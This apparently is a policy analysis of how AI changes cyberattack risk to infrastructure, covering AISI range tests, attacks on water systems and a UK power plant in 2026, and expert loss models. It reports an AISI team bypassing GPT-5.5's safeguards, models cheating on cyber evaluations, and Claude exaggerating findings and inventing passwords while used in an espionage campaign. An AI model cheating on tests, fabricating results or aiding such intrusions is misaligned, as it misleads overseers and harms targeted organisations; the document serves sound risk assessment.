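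Each of AISI's ranges contains a route to the goal because the designers put one there. A real network may have no such route, or only one that nobody has found. The model also starts with access to the network, so its score does not account for the chance that it would fail to get in.

The tests' largest omission is probably active defenders. Nobody monitors the test network or tries to remove the intruder, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI's results therefore support the narrow conclusion that the best models can attack small, poorly defended networks by themselves once someone has given them access. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests.

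Real industrial attacks also tend to take much longer than an attempt on a range, which gives defenders more time. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* reports an average of 185 days between an attacker's early activity and an effect on industrial systems. The company sells security products, and AI might shorten the gap. But many attackers have evidently needed months of preparation that a range leaves out.

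A short simulation cannot reproduce everything that protects a physical plant, such as a separate safety system or staff who can switch to manual control. A plant may also combine equipment of different ages in ways its own engineers find hard to follow. Success on a simulated control system is evidence of general skill, but a model might still fail on a plant it has never seen.

The ranges also don't test whether a model could attack many places together, which the largest blackout scenarios require. Suppose an attack needs ten independent sites to fail on the same day, and a model has a 30% chance at each. The chance that all ten fail is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about six in a million. If the model could make five unnoticed attempts at each site, its chance per site would rise to 83%, and its chance of disrupting all ten would rise to about 16%, more than 25,000 times higher with no increase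 in skill. Whether defenders notice the early failures can therefore matter more than the model's score. The sites might not be independent, however, if they all use the same equipment.

Models can also cheat on tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut can get credit for a skill it doesn't have, unless testers read its records closely enough to notice.

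### Which omissions make the scores too low

The main reason a score may be too low is that the model ran out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On the shorter tasks, AISI usually allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare models over several years. When it allowed 50 million, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. A criminal who expected a large ransom could afford far more tokens than a routine test allows, and token prices tend to fall.

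Models in these tests also work alone with basic software, while real attackers can help a model when it gets stuck. This could matter a lot for Cooling Tower, where the April models stopped at an IT problem that a competent human might have solved. An attacker does not need to complete every step either. Colonial Pipeline and DP World Australia both stopped their own services after finding an intruder, so an attack that would score badly on a range could still interrupt deliveries.

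Even the lack of defenders may be realistic for some industrial sites. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any monitoring, according to figures from the industrial security firm Dragos in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. An undefended range could be a fair approximation of the office network of a small water company with no monitoring or security staff, but it probably overstates the danger to a large electricity company.

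These errors do not cancel out predictably, so converting a score into expected losses requires further estimates from experts. Scores are more useful for comparing models given the same test, since most of the omissions affect all of them.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it releases the parameters. Users can also remove any safeguards built into the model.

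Closed models are not completely secure either. AISI's experts took about six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch.

Closed models still lead open-weight models, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lead in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in that test was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on single-skill tasks, but on the ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI tested overall ability rather than cyber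 skill alone and found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Some private tests suggested a smaller gap. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results are compatible with AISI's, because an open-weight model may do well on single tasks and still fail to complete a long operation. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of The Last Ones.

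In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the range in one attempt out of ten. It did so little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range. But K3 was much weaker than the best models at exploiting flaws. It achieved the most serious result on none of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

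Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a full attempt on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with $85 for the two Claude models, though DeepSeek's model made less progress on the range.

A developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who removed the safeguards would find less to misuse. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective, though further training might undo the effect.

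Leaving material out of training data may work less well against hacking, because models may get much of their hacking ability from general skill in programming and reasoning. Claude Opus 5 did better on cyber tasks than the earlier Opus 4.8, although Anthropic did not train it specifically for them. Anthropic thinks the model's skill at these tasks probably came from general improvement. If this is right, a developer would find it hard to remove the ability to attack without also making the model worse at writing and repairing software. Leaving material out could still be worthwhile where it is specialised and hard to find elsewhere, as some knowledge of industrial equipment may be.

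### Tests of AI in defence

A model that can find a way into a network can show the owner what to repair. To test this, AISI's engineers spent two weeks using several models to look for faults in a copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

The models found several serious faults that nobody had noticed, and the engineers fixed them. One fault would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work without permission. Exploiting it required combining five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in computing costs, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

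Those figures leave out staff time, which was the larger expense for one method. The engineers first asked a model to read the platform's source code and list possible faults. This was easy to start and produced the most warnings of severe problems, but many were exaggerated, harmless in practice or already dealt with elsewhere. Only the most experienced engineers could pick out the real problems, and the method took more of their time than any other. Letting a model explore the live copy, alone or with a researcher approving each action, took longer to prepare but gave clearer results.

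The exercise also provided some of the evidence that the ranges did not, because the platform had working defences. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security problem, while a more advanced system recognised some of its aggressive behaviour as abnormal. This suggests that basic monitoring may offer little protection against an AI agent, though the test did not show whether staff would have stopped a real intruder in time.

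The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates cyber defence across British government departments, published a similar case study, conducted with AISI, in June 2026. Developers have also used their models this way. After Astra broke into the browser and operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for the flaws, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

These results are promising for organisations with modern software and good engineers. AISI owned its platform, understood it well and could test a copy without disturbing anyone. A small water company may have no copy to test and no engineer who can tell true warnings from false ones, and a careless test might stop its equipment. It may also have to wait for a planned shutdown before installing a repair, or for a supplier to write one. A lead of four to seven months over open-weight models is plenty of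 time to correct a setting in the cloud, but could easily pass before the company has updated its pumps.

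## Attacks on real infrastructure in which AI was reported

In the summer of 2026, attackers interfered with the controls of water systems in at least a dozen American states. In August, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write programs for attacking industrial controllers. News reports often presented the water system attacks and the warning as one story, although the public evidence connects them only loosely.

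### What it can mean that AI was involved

A headline about an AI-assisted attack may be based on any of three claims. The easiest to establish is that the attackers used AI at some stage, since investigators can find evidence of this in an AI developer's logs or in files on an attacker's server. It is harder to establish that the attackers needed AI, because that requires knowing what they could have done without it. The most important claim for the public is that AI made the damage worse, by adding victims or making the stoppage last longer.

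Suppose a group takes a week to write a program that stops a town's water pump for an hour. With an AI model, the group writes it in an afternoon. The group has used AI but did not need it, and the town is no worse off. But if the group spends the rest of the week attacking other towns, AI has increased the total damage, even though each attack is as mild as before.

How much AI increases the number of disrupted utilities depends on how many the attackers can reach. A group that tries 20 utilities a month and succeeds at 10% of them disrupts two. If AI lets it try 100 a month at the same success rate, it disrupts ten. But if only 60 utilities have controllers it can reach, and it tries each once, it disrupts only six. Working faster would not raise that number, and each utility that disconnects its controllers from the internet lowers it further.

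### Water systems in at least twelve states

In the last week of July, malicious activity affected technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Authorities were still looking for the source on 30 July, the Associated Press reported in *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). The federal government warned water systems that day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Feds issue warning to local water systems over increased cyberattacks* (2026).

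The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged utilities to take exposed systems offline. A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that Iran was behind the Minnesota attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). By early August, at least twelve states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

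The physical effects seem to have been small. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some towns the attackers changed the water pressure and officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. Low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes through leaks, so a utility may tell people to boil their water before anyone has found contamination. A notice is a nuisance for most households and more serious for a hospital or a food factory.

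The case against Iran grew stronger in the autumn. In November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). It described a sustained campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. US agencies have tied this hacking group to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The group used to put political messages on operators' screens and has moved on to tampering with safety controls. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) identifies CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier attacks on American water utilities.

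These findings concern who carried out the attacks and don't establish that AI helped cause a pressure change or a boil-water notice. The main official evidence of AI use against such equipment appeared about three weeks after the Minnesota attacks, in an advisory that didn't name an attacker.

### The advisory of 19 August

In a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat* (2026), the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency said that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers exposed to the internet. The most affected sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, and food and agriculture. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools.

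The advisory described attackers studying controllers and improving their scripts, probably to prepare for later disruption. The attackers also wrote data to controllers, possibly to test what they could do. The agencies listed equipment damage, safety incidents and cascading failures among the possible consequences, but did not report that any had happened.

The statement that attackers used AI deserves considerable weight because the NSA and FBI have access to intelligence that outsiders lack. The statement about skill and time is harder to assess because the agencies did not publish a comparison with attackers who worked without AI, or an estimate of how long a script used to take. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the time fell from a month to a day or from two days to one, which would have different consequences.

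Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, the company that tested AI models on planning industrial attacks, agreed with the agencies' judgement. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said in Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (2026). He also argued that the reconnaissance is the first half of a disruptive attack and that the second half takes little effort.

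The second part of this claim is doubtful, because Help Net Security found that reaching machinery depends mainly on how well the attacker understands it. AI can explain a controller's manual, but the manual doesn't show what the controller operates at a particular site. The same model may run a pump in one town and a valve in another.

The advisory also does not tie its unnamed attackers to the summer's water disruptions. US agencies had said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were attacking controllers from several manufacturers, and the August advisory covered one part of that activity. It's reasonable to suspect that some of the same people were involved in both, but they might have used AI for one operation and familiar methods for another.

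### What officials and researchers have found since August

On 30 November, CISA said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. This is stronger evidence than the August advisory because it concerns incidents that CISA had handled.

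According to CISA, the agents let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more kinds of routes into each one, but do not change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit. That supports the claim that AI increases the number of victims, as in the example of the group that attacks more towns. But the alert does not name a utility or describe any interruption of water or power. "Critical infrastructure" also includes banks and hospitals, and an intrusion at a power company may affect only its office IT.

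*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies had suffered such attacks. It also cites Canadian officials who handled incidents in which attackers gained high-level access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing a target. Companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. AI may account for much of this increase, but so may the conflict with Iran, better detection or a few very active groups.

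The closest evidence for infrastructure concerns CyberAv3ngers. The security company Recorded Future found that the group had moved AI from personal chatbot accounts onto its own servers, according to *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) by IntelFusions, a site that summarises security research. In *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, Sabin (2026) also reported in December that researchers had found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure.

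In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to the group after it had asked ChatGPT for help researching industrial controllers. OpenAI concluded that the model had given the group only limited help, which it could have obtained from public tools without AI. Models have improved greatly since then, so this finding is weak evidence of what the group gained from AI in 2026, but it does illustrate that attackers can use AI for help they could get without it.

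In October, an attack disabled refrigeration in French supermarkets. On 9 November, IntelFusions reports, France attributed it to a unit of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command, and estimates of the losses have risen from several million euros to tens of millions. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers probably belongs to the same unit, but it has not independently tied the group's servers to the French attack. Finding AI on those servers is therefore not evidence that the attackers used AI in France.

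### The British power plant

In August, *The Telegraph* reported that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a British power plant. The small plant was offline for four days in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* notes that the attacks on American water systems happened the same month. Tahir (2026) reports in *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* that officials issued an alert to the energy sector and that suspicion fell on hackers linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

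The shutdown had no effect on Britain's wider power supply, according to *The Telegraph*. Grid operators keep spare generating capacity because power stations often break down, and the loss of a small one is well within what they plan for. But the plant was shut for four days, which is a long stoppage for its owner and much longer than the power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

Little else is public. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin in August that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. He had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Public accounts of the shutdown contain no evidence that the attackers used AI, although Sabin's article discusses the shutdown under a headline about AI.

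News coverage also reported the shutdown alongside US sanctions on Iranian hackers, which the Treasury announced on 24 August. *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) reports that those sanctioned included at least six men accused of working for an operation inside Iran's intelligence ministry. The ministry is separate from the Revolutionary Guards, so the sanctions do not help to establish who shut down the plant.

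### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

Anthropic reported the best-known early case of an automated attack in November 2025. It said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases, and its aim was not to stop a service. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

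Anthropic had direct evidence that the group used Claude because it could see the group's requests. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. Such errors are more serious in an attack on a physical process than in spying, where a false password wastes some time, because an attacker acting on invented information might damage the wrong equipment or give the intrusion away.

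Several security researchers criticised the report because Anthropic had not published the technical evidence that other defenders would need to check it or look for the same intruders. Some doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than ordinary users did. Others thought the "80% to 90%" figure meant little unless Anthropic also explained how difficult the remaining work was. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence.

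Some of this criticism is weaker now. AI models have since completed long simulated attacks by themselves, and CISA has responded to real intrusions by AI agents, so the degree of automation that Anthropic described no longer seems surprising. The complaint about missing evidence is still fair. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the group would have broken into the same organisations without Claude. That seems quite possible, since Chinese state hackers had been carrying out such intrusions for two decades.

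Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, argued in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that it would be "a very small step" from such a campaign to having a model pick out hospitals and take them offline. This is plausible for attacks on office systems, which ransomware groups already use to disable hospitals, but attacking machinery would be a larger step.

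In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude over about a month to steal data from Mexican public bodies, including Monterrey's water utility. The security firm Gambit Security had found the hacker's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the public bodies Gambit named said they had found no breach. The reported harm was data theft, which did not require control of the utility's pumps.

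| Case | Did the attackers use AI? | Did they need it? | Did AI make the damage worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes (Anthropic) | Perhaps for the pace of the work | Unknown; data theft only |
| Monterrey's water utility, reported February 2026 | Yes (Gambit Security) | Unknown | Unknown; data theft only |
| US water systems, July and August 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
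| British power plant, July 2026 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Exposed controllers in the August advisory | Yes (five US agencies) | It cut the skill and time required, according to the agencies | The agencies reported no damage |
| Incidents in CISA's November alert | Yes (CISA) | Not for the methods, which were unchanged | Probably, by adding victims |

### Similar attacks before capable AI

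Attackers broke into water systems long before AI could help them much. In 2013, an Iranian hacker gained access to the control system of the Bowman Dam in New York State (OODA Loop, *The Water Sector Is Being Threatened. That Should Worry Everyone*). The hacker could not have opened the dam's gate, because staff had disconnected it for maintenance. In October 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, US agencies warned in *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* of attacks on water utilities' office IT and operational technology.

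The closest precedent came in November 2023, when CyberAv3ngers attacked internet-exposed controllers at American water facilities. At the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa in Pennsylvania, the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line. Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* judged that the attack was part of a worldwide and probably opportunistic campaign. Chatbots at the time were far less capable than the models of 2026, so the same group could stop equipment at a water utility with little or no help from AI.

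The group's preparations for 2026 also look patient and conventional. *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that the group spent 18 months building and rotating a set of rented servers, some of which it had leased more than two years before the US government revealed the campaign. It needed no custom malware because it could connect to exposed controllers much as an engineer would. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) similarly concludes that the attacks took months to prepare.

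Even so, the attacks of 2026 were worse than those of 2023. They reached more than 30 systems in one state within a week, and the group had gone from defacing screens to tampering with safety controls. AI may explain the change, but so may the group's additional two and a half years of practice. The war with Iran, about six months old by August 2026, also gave Iranian hackers a stronger reason to cause disruption than they had in 2023. Some of the servers date from well before the war, so the group may have been able to attack before it decided to do so.

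A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations. A study like the one Crosignani and colleagues did on NotPetya would need to compare two groups of attackers, one with AI and one without, that had the same motives and attacked similar utilities in the same months. No such comparison exists. The next best evidence would be the attackers' own records, which might show whether they had tried and failed to write a working script before using a model.

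Without that evidence, it seems very likely that attacks on exposed controllers would have continued without AI, and likely that AI now lets more attackers take part. Experts have generally described the change this way. Those Sabin interviewed in August said that AI reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs but does not change the basic methods. Mueller said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before attacking it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, told Axios in February that AI was "scaling existing weaknesses" more than creating new kinds of risk.

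An increase in scale can still be serious. Axios reported in the same newsletter that a Russian-speaking group had used AI to plan and manage successful attacks on more than 600 network security devices. Some small-town utilities may have gone years without an attack because they were not worth the effort, rather than because they were secure. If each attack requires less skilled labour, they may become worthwhile targets.

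Faster attacks probably matter less to the smallest utilities than more frequent ones. According to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first point of entry to other systems, 65% faster than in 2024, when the average must have been about 48 minutes. Security staff who take 40 minutes to respond would have stopped the average intruder in 2024 but not in 2025. The change makes little difference to a water company with no monitoring, because it would not have detected the intruder at either speed.

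### Who reports AI, and what they have to gain

Most of the people who comment publicly on these attacks sell protection against them. The five experts whom Sabin quoted in August on AI, the attacks or the state of defences worked for the security companies Nozomi Networks, Noma Security, Qualys, Viakoo and Darktrace. Proctor's company sells security testing. They know the subject partly because it is their business. Their judgement that AI mainly speeds up old methods is more restrained than many headlines, but it also suits companies whose products address old weaknesses.

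A report that criminals used an AI developer's model is embarrassing for the developer, but it also advertises how capable the model is and can support the case for regulating competitors. Government agencies may want a warning to be alarming enough for utilities to act on it. Victims may prefer blaming an advanced AI attack to admitting that they left a controller open to the internet.

The attackers exaggerate too. CyberAv3ngers falsely claimed to have broken into several infrastructure organisations in Israel, according to the US advisory *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). A group that wants to frighten people benefits from news coverage even if its attack does no damage, and mentioning AI makes the coverage more frightening.

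Other biases lead to undercounting. CyberAv3ngers moved AI onto its own servers, which may have made part of its activity harder for AI developers to observe, especially if it used open-weight models. A finished script may not clearly show whether a person or a model wrote it, and a small water company is unlikely to pay for an investigation to find out.

As AI becomes ordinary office software, reports that attackers used it will become less informative. If 70% of hackers use a model, even just to translate messages, then about 70% of damaging attacks will involve AI even if it has no effect on the damage. It would be more useful to compare how often attackers succeed, and how long their victims take to recover, with and without AI. CISA may have some of the records for this from incidents it has handled, but its November alert doesn't include such figures.

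## Expert estimates of how much AI adds, and of which AI risks are worst

Nobody has published comparable records of attacks with and without AI, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the difference. Some studies estimate how much AI adds to the yearly cost of cyberattacks. Others estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe or, in a few cases, human extinction. The estimates vary widely, partly because experts disagree and partly because the studies define harm differently.

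### Four factors behind a year's losses

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the most detailed published attempt to calculate uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly loss from a given type of attack by multiplying four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

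Their worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. They assume that, without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% of attempts would succeed. Each successful attack costs about $0.8 million. Most of that is the victim's recovery costs, and the rest is the average ransom, which is low because about 70% of victims pay nothing.

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

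If AI raises each factor by 50%, 15 groups make 300 attempts each, 9.6% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1.2 million.

15 × 300 × 0.096 × $1.2 million ≈ $518 million a year

The loss is about five times as large (1.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 5.06), although no single factor has doubled. Reductions by defenders multiply too, so cutting each of the new factors by a third would return the loss to $102 million.

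The model also calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, because it assumes that every step must succeed. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 76% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6.4% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step by a tenth, to about 84%, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time. In reality, an attack can cause disruption without completing every step. Colonial Pipeline shut itself down before any intruder had reached its pumping equipment.

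### Nine scenarios, one human panel

Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In two of them, highly capable groups sabotage American electricity companies. One attack cuts power to tens of thousands of customers of a regional company, and the other to about a million customers of a much larger company.

For each scenario, the team used past incidents and security reports to estimate what the four factors would be without AI. To estimate how AI would change them, it used two standard tests of AI models as a guide. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software faults that companies had paid people to report. The team asked what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. For instance, an expert might have to judge how many criminal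 groups would attempt a given kind of ransomware attack if an AI could find a particular fault for them.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for the ransomware scenario only, then discussed and revised them. SaferAI's shorter account of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimates that assessing one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks of work.

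For the other eight scenarios, including attacks on electricity companies, the team took its estimates of what AI adds from an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It instructed the model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware researcher or an intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible figures.

The human panel disagreed about what limits ransomware groups. Some members thought the hardest part of entering the business was getting into an established gang, which takes money and a reputation more than technical skill. One gang had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other members expected AI to bring in people who would work without a gang.

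### What the model found for infrastructure

The team calculated expected losses with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. With the 2025 models, losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, including both electricity scenarios, and the largest rise was in the email fraud scenario. With the hypothetical AI, losses were higher still.

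According to the simulated experts, the 2025 models could not yet help much with the most sophisticated parts of an attack on the large electricity company, but an AI that could solve the hardest test tasks would, raising the chance of success. In their estimates for such an AI, the number of groups attacking large facilities grew relative to the number attacking small ones, but the number of successful attacks each year rose more at small facilities. Small utilities would not necessarily suffer more of the additional damage, because the team put the economic stakes at the large utility about ten times higher.

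Even the larger scenario is far smaller than the $100 billion blackout GovAI studied, which would affect about 100 million people. So the results cannot show whether AI makes a blackout of that size more likely.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts reasoned that the 2025 models might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think the method also lowered the result. For quantities such as losses, the model works out an average from the lowest value (*a*), the most likely value (*m*) and the highest value (*b*):

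average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely loss is $20 million and the range runs from $10 million to $120 million. The average, or expected, loss is then $35 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely loss but narrows the range to between $15 million and $30 million, the expected loss falls by 40%, to about $21 million. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way, so the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios deserves little weight.

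The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario. This is surprising, because CISA found that AI agents let attackers target more organisations. The simulated experts reasoned that each extra attempt raises the risk of getting caught and that groups would lack the computers and staff to make many more. CISA's finding is stronger evidence on this point because it comes from real incidents, but it includes no figures.

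### Why the totals are uncertain

Both the human panel and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%. Three of the four factors are quantities, so these gaps multiply, and halving all three would cut the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in losses was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

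If human experts would also have given higher figures for the electricity scenarios, the published uplift for those scenarios is too low. But the human panel's estimates may have been too high. A few very large estimates pulled up the average, and some answers suggest that members found the task confusing. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

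The model assumes that defenders do not improve and that attackers can use an AI's full capabilities without being limited by safeguards. Both assumptions inflate its estimate of losses. The model also counts only monetary losses, so it includes deaths only through their financial cost.

The model also cannot estimate the risk from kinds of attackers who do not yet exist. If amateurs never sabotage power grids today, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and they left out amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic. But Steve Newman's worry about AI was that it might give a state's abilities to people who lack a state's caution, and the model is little help in assessing that possibility.

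The "current" results are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the level for one of the two tests by solving 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic gave it. The best models of spring 2026 did far better than Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's tests. An attacker with full access to a leading model in late 2026 is probably closer to the study's hypothetical case than to its "current" one.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They describe the results as illustrative and think the results are more useful for comparing parts of the problem than for predicting losses. SaferAI has not yet checked the model against real incidents.

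A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned whether the method is worth the effort. The reader thought experts would probably give better answers if researchers described an AI model to them in detail and simply asked how much damage it would do. Experts thinking about the whole problem could allow for sudden changes, such as a rush of new attackers once a type of attack becomes very profitable, which a formula that treats the factors as independent would miss.

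SaferAI argues that the formula makes people state their assumptions, so critics can identify the one they reject. SaferAI cites a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, the first to calculate the chance of an accident in this way. Critics attacked the study's figures, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the huge failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, which later led Perrow to the theory of normal accidents, began with such minor faults.

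### Estimates for attacks that spread by themselves

NotPetya did so much damage because it was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how AI might change the risk of similar attacks. In each round of a survey run between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti questioned 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

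Respondents compared two versions of 2026. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, anyone could download an AI that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do, within three months, a kind of work that now requires elite attackers. With that AI available, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage that year roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

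This effect is larger than most of the evidence from real attacks would suggest, but it depends on AI reaching a level it had not reached when the survey took place. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because models improved so much in 2026. They also regard the damage figures as accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, because the survey had about 20 respondents.

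*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a larger panel's estimates of how AI would affect ordinary cybercrime. The median AI expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it progressed rapidly. The difference does not show AI's total effect, because AI would already be a capable assistant in the slow scenario. Many respondents also expected the extra losses to come mainly from fraud, which can wipe out a household's savings without disrupting infrastructure or supply chains.

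### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

All of these estimates depend on how well defenders use AI. AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that better tools on both sides might help attackers at first and defenders later.

An attacker can use a fault only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not repaired it. Suppose each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one fault, and the defender immediately repairs every fault it finds. Of 100 faults, the attacker can then use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). With poor tools, neither side finds many faults. With moderate tools, the attacker finds many that the defender has missed. With excellent tools, the defender finds and repairs nearly all of them.

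This good outcome depends on prompt repairs. If the defender repairs only a share *r* of the faults it finds in time to stop the attacker from using them, the number left is 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*). The table compares immediate repair of every fault the defender finds with repair of half.

| Chance that each side finds a given fault | Faults left if defenders repair all they find | Faults left if they repair half in time |
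|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws in time, better tools help the attacker at every level, and defenders never gain the later advantage. A browser company that can update a billion computers in a week is close to the middle column, while a waterworks that waits months for a planned shutdown is closer to the right-hand one.

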